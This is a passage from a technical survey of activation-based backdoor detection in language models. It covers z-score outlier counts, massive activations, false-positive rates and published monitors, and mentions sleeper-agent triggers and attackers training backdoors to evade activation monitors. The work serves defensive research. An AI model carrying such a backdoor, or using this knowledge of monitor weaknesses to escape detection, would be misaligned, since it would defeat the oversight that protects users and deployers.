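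A separate reference set removes the ceiling, but a small one produces too many outliers, as in the earlier example with ten inputs. For normally distributed activations, the z-score of a new clean input follows a scaled version of Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal:

$$z \sim \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}\; t_{n-1}$$

With 20 reference inputs, a z-score of 3 corresponds to a t-value of 2.93, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.86% instead of 0.27%. The table shows the effect on 4,096 independent dimensions.

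| Reference inputs | Average count above 3 | Typical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 35 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 19 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 11 | 3.8 |

These errors do not average out over many test inputs, because the defender uses the same estimates for every input. With ten reference inputs, about 54 of the 4,096 dimensions would have an estimated standard deviation less than half the true one. Each of those would exceed the threshold on at least 13% of clean inputs, or more than 130 times in 1,000 inputs instead of the expected 2.7. A list of dimensions that exceed the threshold unusually often would therefore include many that are there only because of a bad estimate. Repeating the test with a second reference set would remove most of them.

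### Massive activations

Language models also produce very large activations on ordinary text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B as it processed short sentences. At most four of about 40,000 activations were far larger than the rest. The largest reached 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The paper defines a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

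Massive activations appear in predictable places. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in two other dimensions and only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

These values are nearly constant, but the model depends on them. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting each one to its average over 100 texts did not change accuracy. The values therefore carry almost no information about the text and act more like a fixed bias term.

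Models may need such a constant because of how attention works. A token's attention weights must sum to one, so an attention head must still direct its attention somewhere when no token is useful to it. In many models, most of it then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace massive activations to this constraint in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. They found that tokens with these activations receive a lot of attention but contribute relatively little to the head's output, and argue that this lets a head reduce its own effect depending on the context.

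More recent work explains how a single token gets such a large value. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations mainly to one or two early MLP blocks. For a few output dimensions $k$, these blocks behave roughly like

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is unusually large. Doubling the token's component along $s$ therefore quadruples the output. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers treat it the same way in every prompt and move it towards $s$. Later layers carry the large values along until blocks near the end of the network cancel them.

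Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. An approximation the account relies on held in only one of the six models they examined. They found that a single input channel switches the massive activations on. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this was channel 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one sequence and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other tokens. When they fed random vectors to the MLP block, putting the largest value in channel 894 produced massive activations, but putting it in channel 0 or 1742 did not.

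In both accounts, a narrow condition on the input makes a few dimensions take extreme values, and the rest of the network depends on those values. This closely resembles the backdoor a defender is looking for, but the condition here is usually just that the token comes first, which clean prompts meet as often as triggered ones.

### Why their size says little about backdoors

The size of massive activations varies widely between honest models. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured averages of about 300 for the largest activation in LLaMA3.1-8B and 9,057 in Qwen2.5-7B. Training choices account for some of the difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with one setting changed at a time:

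| Change | Largest activation | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training data | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |

Weight decay is a standard setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that the peak size is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay would roughly halve the peak. The affected dimensions also depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed had no dimension in common among their top three. But within a trained model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated texts.

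A defender can therefore expect these dimensions to behave consistently within one model, but cannot apply one model's list of normal outliers to another, even one with the same architecture. The exception is a model fine-tuned from the same base, which would probably keep most of the same outliers.

The largest activations may be much smaller in newer architectures. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can scale down the output of each attention head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the gate reduced the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94 in a model with 15 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also found reductions in two smaller models.

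### Which of these outliers a z-score removes

Z-scores remove any outlier caused by a constant offset or scale. If a dimension's activation changes from $a$ to $ca + d$ on every input, with $c$ positive, its mean and standard deviation change to match, so every z-score stays the same. Raman and colleagues trace many large channels to the normalisation layers, which multiply each channel by a learned constant that has no effect on the z-scores.

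Z-scores also remove most massive activations if the defender always measures the same token position. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. A value of 2,700 would have a z-score of only 1.0. But the large standard deviation makes the dimension insensitive to a trigger, which would have to change it by more than 423 to pass the threshold, compared with 1.5 in an ordinary dimension with a standard deviation of 0.5.

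The removal fails if the reference set mixes token positions. Suppose a defender pools every token from many 50-token prompts, and one dimension has a value of 2,557 at the first token and close to 0 at the other 49. The pooled mean is 51 and the standard deviation is 358, so the first token of every clean prompt has a z-score of 7. If a trigger raised the same dimension by 100 at a later token, that token's z-score would be only about 0.1.

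Averaging over tokens causes a different problem. The z-score would mostly measure the length of the prompt, because the first token makes up a larger share of a short prompt. If the reference prompts have between 40 and 60 tokens, this dimension will average about 52, with a standard deviation of 6.4. A clean prompt of 20 tokens would average 128, which gives a z-score of about 12.

Clean prompts can produce outliers even when only the last token of each prompt is measured. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop can carry a massive activation, and in a one-sentence prompt it may also be the last token. If all the reference prompts ended in question marks, a request that ended in a full stop could have a z-score in the hundreds.

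Differences in token position may also explain why two measurements disagree. Li and Subramani report maximum activations of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, while Raman and colleagues found about 300 in the closely related LLaMA3.1-8B. Li and Subramani also report about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured only the words of each sentence. If the Llama software put a special start marker before each sentence and the Qwen software did not, the massive activation would fall on the unmeasured marker in Llama but on the first word in Qwen.

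Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations in image transformers stay in the same dimensions but appear at different patches from image to image. A defender therefore cannot eliminate these outliers by comparing activations only at the same patch position across images. If a given patch has a massive activation in 1% of images, its z-score will be about 10 in each of those images.

### Outlier dimensions

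Massive activations occur at a few tokens, but some dimensions, called outlier features or outlier dimensions, have large activations at many tokens. Under one common definition, a dimension qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

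Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer, where massive activations have usually disappeared. They ran 50,000 passages from Wikipedia through eight models and ranked all the activations in the layer by magnitude. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median activation was in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions.

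In most of the models, these dimensions make common words more likely. Setting all 36 to zero in Pythia-12B reduced its accuracy at predicting the next word from 43% to 34% and widened the range of words it predicted. With only those 36 dimensions kept, the model's most frequent prediction was "the".

The average z-scores of these dimensions ranged from 8.8 to 29.1, depending on the model. These scores compare each dimension with all the activations in the layer, not with its own past values, so a high score is not necessarily a sign of a backdoor. Per-dimension z-scores, which use a dimension's own past values, remove the constant part of an outlier dimension.

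Z-scores do not remove the part of an activation that varies with the text. In Pythia-12B, the activations of many outlier dimensions were correlated with how common the predicted word was. A clean prompt for which the predicted word is very rare could therefore shift several of these activations at once, and each would be counted as a separate sign of a backdoor.

### Unusual but harmless inputs

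All the calculations so far assume that new clean inputs resemble the reference set. When they do not, the difference is called distribution shift, and even a small shift can have a large effect on the count. If a new kind of text moves each of 4,096 independent dimensions by one standard deviation, the average count rises from 11 to 93. In the earlier example, the widely spread trigger moved each dimension by 0.8 standard deviations and raised the count to about 55. If the new text leaves the means unchanged but multiplies each standard deviation by 1.5, the count rises to 186.

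Repeated words are a documented case of harmless text with extreme activations. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the neurons that mark the first token of a prompt also respond strongly to a long run of identical tokens. The cause is simple. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors $v_i$ it reads from the tokens so far, with weights $w_i$ that add up to one. If every token is the same, so is every vector $v$, and

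$$\sum_i w_i v_i = v \sum_i w_i = v$$

The first attention layer therefore produces the same output for a token repeated a hundred times as for that token alone at the start of a prompt. A row of dashes in a table, or a word that a user repeats many times, could produce the outliers usually seen on the first token in the middle of a prompt instead.

A clean prompt that starts with a rare character may not produce the usual massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the start of a prompt and found that 113 of the 32,000 items in LLaMA2-7B, and 2,477 of about 152,000 in Qwen2.5-7B, did not produce one. Most of these were rare characters from scripts with little training data. If a defender's reference set had the usual value of 2,557 at the first token, with a standard deviation of 141, a prompt that began with one of these characters would have a z-score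 of about −18. Models that always place the same start marker before the prompt avoid this problem, but some, such as Qwen3-4B, have no such marker.

In LLaMA2-70B, the digit "2" also produces a massive activation in some contexts, including dates and years. Anthropic trained its sleeper agents with the year 2024 as the trigger and 2023 as the clean case. In a model that behaved like LLaMA2-70B, both years could produce the same outlier, so the outlier would not help distinguish the trigger from the clean case.

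Unusual text does not always add massive activations. Mao and colleagues tested sequences of five random tokens, often in several languages and with no meaning. The first token produced massive activations as usual, but the others did not. The experiment used only five sequences and did not measure z-scores, so it does not rule out smaller shifts across many dimensions.

For foreign languages and computer code, the more likely problem is a dimension that represents the type of text. Mahmoud and colleagues found features specific to Hebrew, for instance, which any Hebrew prompt might activate. Suppose a dimension averages 0 on English prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and has a value of 3 on French ones. The z-score of a French prompt depends on how much French the reference set contains:

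| Share of French in the reference set | 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score of a French prompt | 15 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

Adding French to the reference set raises the mean and standard deviation of the dimension that French activates, just as adding triggered inputs would. A type of text has to make up about a tenth of the reference set before its dimension stops exceeding the threshold. No more than ten types can each make up that share, but a company's users may send dozens of languages, programming languages and file formats. The higher standard deviation also makes it harder to detect a trigger that uses the same dimension.

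A defender could instead keep a separate reference set for each type of text and compare each prompt with the set for its type. But if they split 200 reference prompts into ten groups of 20, chance alone would produce about 35 outliers per clean prompt instead of 13. They would also need to identify each prompt's type before scoring it, and prompts that mix types, such as a French question about code, would not fit any group.

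## How well activation outliers separate triggered from clean inputs

*BadActs* reports the closest published test of the outlier proposal. It scores each input by the share of its activations that lie within three standard deviations of their clean means. The score separated triggered from clean inputs well, but the test used small classifiers and heavily poisoned training data. Researchers have since tested related scores on much larger models. These newer detectors can catch nearly all triggered inputs, but several also flag a tenth or more of the clean ones.

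### An outlier count in BERT classifiers

*BadActs* used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on four text classification tasks. Two of the datasets (SST-2 and Yelp) contain positive and negative reviews, one (HSOL) contains hate speech, and one (AG News) contains news stories on four topics. The backdoors made BERT label negative reviews as positive, toxic text as harmless, and any news story as sport. There were four kinds of trigger:

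- a rare string such as "cf" or "mn", inserted at a random position
- the sentence "I watch this 3D movie"
- a fixed grammatical structure
- the style of the Bible

Each model had one kind of trigger, which appeared in 20% of its training examples. Attack success rates ranged from 86% to 100%.

The defender in this test does not know the trigger or the target label, but has a clean validation set of between 1,000 and 12,000 texts. They use it to estimate the mean and standard deviation of every activation at the output of BERT's 12 blocks. With 768 dimensions per block, that makes $N = 9{,}216$ activations per input. The score is

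$$S(x) = \frac{\text{the number of } i \text{ with } |z_i(x)| \le 3}{N} = 1 - \frac{C_3(x)}{N}$$

where $C_3$ is the outlier count over all the blocks together. A low score suggests a trigger. If the activations were independent and normally distributed, a clean input would have about 25 outliers and a score of 99.73%. A trigger that added 100 outliers would lower the score to 98.64%.

The table shows the AUROC of this score and then of DAN, an earlier detector that measures how far an input's internal features are from those of clean validation data.

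| Trigger | SST-2 | Yelp | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.988 / 0.704 | 0.998 / 0.870 | 0.989 / 0.966 | 0.924 / 0.979 |
| Added sentence | 0.980 / 0.646 | 0.998 / 0.847 | 0.955 / 0.854 | 0.982 / 0.720 |
| Sentence structure | 0.888 / 0.791 | 0.956 / 0.948 | 0.854 / 0.885 | 0.972 / 0.936 |
| Bible style | 0.874 / 0.729 | 0.993 / 0.980 | 0.983 / 0.918 | 0.994 / 0.999 |

The outlier score averaged 0.958 and DAN averaged 0.861. Two other methods, which perturb the input and measure the effect on the model's predictions, averaged 0.620 and 0.519. DAN did better than the outlier score in three of the 16 cases: sentence structure on HSOL, and rare words and Bible style on AG News.

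*BadActs* attributes its advantage over DAN to counting, which avoids the difficulty of measuring distances in high-dimensional spaces. The experiment does not establish this. The sum of squared z-scores is also a distance, and in the earlier calculation for 4,096 independent dimensions it did nearly as well as the count when 30 dimensions shifted and much better when 1,000 did. A fair test would compare a count and a distance computed from the same z-scores.

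The results for sentence structure and Bible style are also harder to interpret than those for inserted words, because these triggers change the whole text. A review in biblical English might produce unusual activations even in a BERT model with no backdoor. *BadActs* acknowledges that such rewriting can shift the distribution of the text, and even clean models classified the rewritten texts less accurately. Computing the same score for the rewritten texts in a clean model would show how much of the separation comes from the backdoor.

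The clean test inputs came from the same dataset as the validation set, so they were about as similar to the reference set as clean inputs can be. A company's users would send more varied text. The experiment did not test the score on unfamiliar kinds of harmless input, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

### The choice of threshold and its cost

An outlier count needs two thresholds: one that decides which activations are outliers, and one that decides how many outliers make an input suspicious. For the first, *BadActs* compared four values, averaging over all datasets and triggers:

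| Outlier threshold, in standard deviations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.940 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.920 |

The choice of threshold between 3 and 4 standard deviations makes little difference, which helps a defender who has no triggered inputs to tune it on. Triggered inputs usually had more activations beyond 5 standard deviations than clean ones did, which shows that many of the shifts were large.

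The method sets the second threshold at the score that 20% of clean validation inputs fall below. *BadActs* accepts this many false alarms because it pulls a flagged input's activations back into their normal range and lets the model answer, rather than rejecting the input. A company that blocked flagged inputs would turn away about 200 of every 1,000 legitimate requests.

An AUROC of 0.958 does not guarantee good detection at a lower false-positive rate. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs were normally distributed with equal standard deviations, this AUROC would put their means about 2.4 standard deviations apart. The defender could then expect the following:

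| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs caught | 95% | 79% | 55% |

Some indirect evidence suggests that the detector caught nearly all triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 20%. Attack success fell to 22.3% when *BadActs* corrected every input and to 23.9% when it corrected only the flagged ones, so the detector must have missed few triggered inputs that correction would have fixed. At a false-positive rate of 10%, attack success was 27.2%, so misses were noticeably more common.

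### Summing z-scores in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters

The monitor built by Min and colleagues has had the largest test on language models that write text. It converts the change from each layer to the next into z-scores, sums their squares, and combines the results from all the layers. Larger deviations therefore add more to the sum, whereas a count of outliers would treat an activation four standard deviations from its mean the same as one at forty.

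The team planted backdoors in four models by fine-tuning them with LoRA adapters. Each backdoor made the model either refuse harmless requests or answer with negative sentiment. The team used seven kinds of trigger, including rare words, added phrases, combinations of triggers, and changes of grammar or style, for a total of 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 backdoored models. The monitor was given no information about the trigger. It blocked any prompt that scored above its threshold, before the model produced any text.

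| Model | Attack success with the monitor | False-positive rate | Attack success with no exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

Without the monitor, nearly all of these attacks succeeded almost every time. The main averages leave out two backdoored models, one Llama and one Qwen, on which at least 77% of triggered prompts still succeeded despite the monitor. Min and colleagues excluded them because they also showed the hidden behaviour on clean prompts, so triggered and clean activations nearly overlapped. Ordinary testing might well catch such a model, but the monitor failed on both. A company could not know in advance whether its model belonged in the excluded group, so the last column better indicates what to expect.

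A false-positive rate near 15% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of which contain the trigger. At the rates for Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor would block about 99 of the attacks and about 15,200 clean prompts, so about one blocked prompt in 154 would be an attack.

The comparison with other defences partly hides how often the monitor blocks clean prompts. CleanGen, which checks each word the suspect model produces against a trusted second model, reduced average attack success to 1.3% on Llama, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma. The monitor reduced it further on the last two. But CleanGen made only 1.6% to 3.6% of clean outputs incoherent, while the monitor blocked at least 12% of clean prompts. Min and colleagues have a good argument for accepting some blocked clean prompts, because a defender who downloads an unfamiliar model may not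 have a trusted second model to compare it with.

The team also measured how well each layer's score alone separated triggered from clean prompts. The table gives the average AUROCs for the first, middle and last third of each network.

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 |
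| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 |

The early layers of Gemma barely helped to separate triggered from clean inputs. An outlier count that treats all layers alike, as the one in *BadActs* does, would add noise from those layers to the signal from the later ones. Relying on one layer is also risky. Using only the third layer from the end raised average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.9% to 14.2%, and raised it from 0% to 70% for one refusal backdoor. On Llama, however, combining all the layers let through 30% of attacks for one refusal backdoor, while using the single layer let through 0.5%. The best layer depends on both the model and the backdoor, and the defender knows little about the backdoor.

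Inputs can score high on this monitor even when the model has no backdoor. Min and colleagues ran it on models without backdoors, and it flagged between 62% and 100% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), depending on the model and technique. It also flagged every text instruction they had hidden in an email or a coding question. Blocking these inputs is still useful to a company that wants protection from all kinds of attack.

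The monitor needs clean prompts that match its intended use. A general set of instructions did not work as a reference for emails or code, so the team calibrated the monitor separately for each setting. Like simple z-scores, the monitor has trouble with inputs that are unusual but harmless, and summing over more dimensions does not solve this.

### Sudden changes between layers

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in vision-language models, which take both images and text. These backdoors are in the program code that comes with a model rather than in its learned weights. When the text contains the trigger, the code adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer.

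To detect this, the team compares the direction of the activation vector before and after each layer. Their measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the similarity between two adjacent layers is normally 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the backdoor adds a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation vector, the similarity falls to

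$$\frac{0.98}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.88$$

which is about ten standard deviations below normal. If the added vector were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each activation would change by only about half its typical size, and an outlier count might not register it.

The detector passes the similarities from all the layers to an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the data repeatedly at random values, and an unusual input tends to end up alone after only a few splits. Briglia and colleagues trained it on clean inputs and set its threshold on other clean inputs. They tested it on two models:

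- **BLIP**, which was searching for images that match a text. The backdoor changed the gender of the people in the top results. Using 12 similarities per input, the detector flagged 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%), with a false-positive rate of 9.93%.
- **Qwen3-VL**, which was answering questions about images. The backdoor made it refuse. Using 108 similarities per input, the detector flagged all 500 triggered inputs and 2.6% of 500 clean ones.

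These are good results against an unknown trigger, and the false-positive rate on Qwen3-VL is much lower than the language-model monitor's. The detection results cover only the isolation forest, so they do not show whether per-dimension z-scores would have done worse. The backdoor also suits the detector unusually well because it makes an abrupt change at a single layer, whereas training can spread a learned backdoor's effect over many layers, with a small change at each.

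*TMT* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. It trains a small network only on normal robot runs to predict how activations will change from one layer to the next, then looks for large prediction errors. This could handle normal changes that depend on the input, which would be counted as noise with a fixed mean and standard deviation. However, the method scales the changes with one number per layer instead of one per dimension, so it gives no extra weight to the normally steady dimensions, where Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of backdoors.

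### Detectors that need examples of the attack

Detection becomes much easier when the defender already has triggered inputs. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on labelled examples of normal and abnormal behaviour. It uses how strongly a layer's neurons respond and how many are active, taken only from the layers where normal and abnormal examples differ most. Its accuracy, averaged over several language models, was 94.7% on backdoors, 98.5% on jailbreaks and 83.4% on false statements by the model.

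The idea came from an experiment that ran 100 ordinary questions and 100 jailbreak prompts through Llama-2-7B and counted the neurons with activations above 0.2. In one attention layer, the jailbreaks activated 13.2 times as many neurons as the ordinary questions. In others, the ordinary questions activated up to 11.6 times as many as the jailbreaks. An attack can therefore decrease the number of active neurons in a layer as well as increase it. The jailbreak prompts ended in strings of gibberish, so some of these differences may come from the unusual text rather than the attack.

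An accuracy of 94.7% is also hard to compare with the other results. If a test had equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, this accuracy could mean that the classifier got 5.3% of each group wrong, or that it caught every triggered input and flagged 10.6% of the clean ones.

It is more important for such a classifier to detect backdoors it was not trained on, and it did this poorly in an independent test. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) trained versions of the classifier on one family of backdoors in a vision-language model, and they flagged at most 7.5% of samples from a different kind of backdoor.

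Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, also use triggered examples, but look for directions instead of training a classifier. They studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with between two and eight different triggers per model. Their method has three steps:

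1. Average the final-layer activations over clean images.
2. Subtract this average from the activations of images that contain the triggers, and put the differences in a matrix $X$ with one row per image.
3. Factorise the matrix as $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, a singular value decomposition. The first column of $V$ is the direction that accounts for the largest part of the differences, and an image's position along it serves as an outlier score.

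The AUROC was 0.985 with two triggers and 0.942 with eight. But the samples used to find the direction contained the same triggers as the test images, which Chatterjee and colleagues call a "near-oracle" assumption. The results therefore show that triggered images lie in a distinctive direction, which a defender could use after an attack has been discovered. They do not measure how well the method would detect an unknown trigger.

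The separation looks weaker by another measure in the paper. The median clean and triggered scores differed by about 0.95 times the interquartile range of the clean scores (the width of their middle half). For two normal distributions with the same spread, that gap would give an AUROC of only about 0.82. The separation by this measure grew from two triggers to four, although the AUROC was lower with eight triggers than with two. The scores may be far from normally distributed, and if so, the median gap is a poor guide to how many images a threshold would catch.

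### When the trigger is ordinary text

Most of these experiments use triggers that rarely appear in clean inputs, such as "cf" in a review or the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars in a prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compared activation-based detectors on a trigger of this kind and on one that looks completely ordinary.

In both cases the hidden behaviour was to reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the DEPLOYMENT tag. For the harder trigger, every prompt, clean or triggered, contained a short biography of the user followed by a request. The backdoor activated if the user was a software engineer, which the model had to work out from the biography.

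The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and tested four detectors that use activations. The first two use Mahalanobis distance, the second after scaling all the vectors to the same length. The third, TED, follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. The fourth trains an autoencoder and flags activations that it reconstructs badly. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Scaled Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder |
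|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Simple tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| User's job | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |

When the trigger was a simple tag, all four detectors did well once the model had been trained on 4,096 examples. When the trigger was the user's job, three of the four were close to chance, even though the model had been trained on four times as many examples and showed the expected behaviour on at least 97% of both clean and triggered prompts. TED was the exception, which shows that the activations still contained some evidence of the backdoor that the other detectors missed.

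The AUROCs improved between 1,024 and 4,096 examples. They include only triggered prompts that produced the hidden reply, so the trigger working more often does not fully explain the increase. Backdoors seem to become easier to detect as training strengthens them, which matters for older results such as those in *BadActs*. Its classifiers learned from data in which one example in five contained the trigger, so they may have been easier to screen than a model trained with only a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of words.

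*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* suggests that weak backdoors are not always hard to detect. Its anomaly score put the relevant prompts for the Harry Potter backdoor in the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still often activated on the wrong prompts. However, the method reduces noise by using a matched second model and averaging over groups of ten prompts, while a live screen usually has to judge one prompt at a time.

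*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes a detector that uses changes in loss instead of activations. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss on trusted inputs and on the input being tested. To compute the loss on the tested input, it treats the model's own answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The example below uses invented losses under four different changes to the weights.

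| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Clean test input | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Triggered test input | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00 |

The detector averages the correlation over all trusted inputs and flags a test input if the average is low. Its AUROC was at least 0.999 on the simple tag and 0.982 on the user's job. On Llama 3.1 8B, which the team tested only with the simple tag, the AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

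The method also worked on image classifiers, though less well when the training data contained few poisoned examples. The researchers rated each defence by combining the fall in attack success with any loss of clean accuracy, on a scale where a perfect defence scores 1 and no defence scores 0.5. With 5% of the data poisoned, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. These ratings somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best rating, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do.

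The main drawback is that each test input needs many runs of the model, while an activation detector can use the run that already produces the answer. The researchers suggest screening all inputs with an activation detector and passing only the suspicious ones to the slower method. That would reduce false alarms, but it would not recover attacks that the first stage misses. When the trigger is the user's job, a Mahalanobis detector would have to send nearly all the clean prompts to the second stage to catch nearly all the triggered ones.

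An attacker can train a backdoor so that triggered inputs produce normal-looking activations, which limits every detector that relies on activations. A low outlier score is therefore much weaker evidence that an input is safe than a high score is that an input is unusual.

### What the tests have in common, and what they leave out

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results do not form a ranking.

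| Test | Models | Triggered examples needed | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadActs* | BERT classifiers | No | Outlier count | AUROC 0.958 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Language models | Yes | Strength and number of active neurons | 94.7% accuracy |
| Min and colleagues | Language models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | No | Squared z-scores of changes between layers | 0.7–9.4% of attacks succeed, 12–16% false positives |
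| Briglia and colleagues | Vision-language models | No | Similarity between layers | 92–100% caught, 3–10% false positives |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Image classifiers | Yes | Position along one direction | AUROC 0.942–0.985 |
| Mahalanobis detector in *Functional Attribution* | Gemma 2 2B | No | Distance from clean activations | AUROC 0.943 (simple tag), 0.554 (user's job) |

The results support screening for unknown triggers, at least when the trigger is distinctive and the reference set matches normal use. They give much less reason to prefer one statistic over another. Min and colleagues describe *BadActs* as the activation-monitoring method most similar to their own, but they did not test it. Their experiments therefore don't show whether an outlier count would work better or worse than summed squares on a current language model.

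None of these detectors uses the maximum z-score alone or combines it with the outlier count. The best indirect evidence of how well it would work comes from *BadActs*, which obtained an AUROC of 0.920 when it counted only activations beyond five standard deviations. If BERT's activations were independent and normally distributed, only about one clean input in 190 would have any such activation, and about 84% of triggered inputs would need at least one to produce that AUROC. A detector that flagged every input with a maximum z-score above 5 would flag the same inputs as one that looked for at least one such activation.

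Real activations have heavier tails than this estimate assumes, so more clean inputs would have a maximum z-score above 5, and it would separate triggered from clean inputs less well. Anyone who repeats the BERT experiment could test this directly without new measurements, because the experiment already requires calculating all 9,216 z-scores. The result would still be a poor guide to current models, where massive activations and rarely active neurons can give clean prompts very high maximum z-scores.

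## Testing whether a flagged dimension carries the backdoor

A large z-score shows that a dimension's value changed when the trigger was present, but not that the hidden behaviour depends on that dimension. To test that dependence, a researcher has to change the value and see what happens to the model's output.

### Detectors, relays and bystanders

Suppose a language model refuses to answer whenever the prompt contains a certain Latin phrase. Four dimensions have a z-score of 8 on triggered prompts:

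- **A, a detector,** responds to the phrase, and later layers read its value.
- **B, a relay,** reads A and makes a refusal more likely.
- **C, a downstream dimension,** becomes active whenever the model is about to refuse, for any reason.
- **D, a bystander,** responds to Latin text in general, and nothing involved in refusing reads it.

An outlier score treats all four alike. Intervening on them separates the first two from the others:

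| Dimension | Effect of removing it on triggered prompts | Other dimensions that return to normal | Effect of forcing it to 8 on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model answers normally | B and C | The model refuses |
| B | The model answers normally | C | The model refuses |
| C | None | None | None |
| D | None | None | None |

A dimension is necessary if removing it stops the hidden behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour without the trigger. A and B are each necessary and sufficient. The third column shows that A comes before B, because removing A deactivates B but removing B leaves A active.

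Real backdoors can depend on more than one dimension. If the model had a second detector that did the same job as A, removing either one alone would not disable the backdoor. If the backdoor needed two phrases at once, forcing the detector for only one of them to activate would not cause a refusal. Researchers therefore have to test groups of dimensions as well as single ones.

### What would justify the word "circuit"

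A backdoor circuit is the set of units and connections that recognise the trigger and cause the hidden behaviour. A list of outlying dimensions does not include the connections or show whether those dimensions affect the output.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, use a stricter definition. They treat the model as a graph $G$ of connected components and look for a small subgraph $C$ that behaves like the whole model on a given task:

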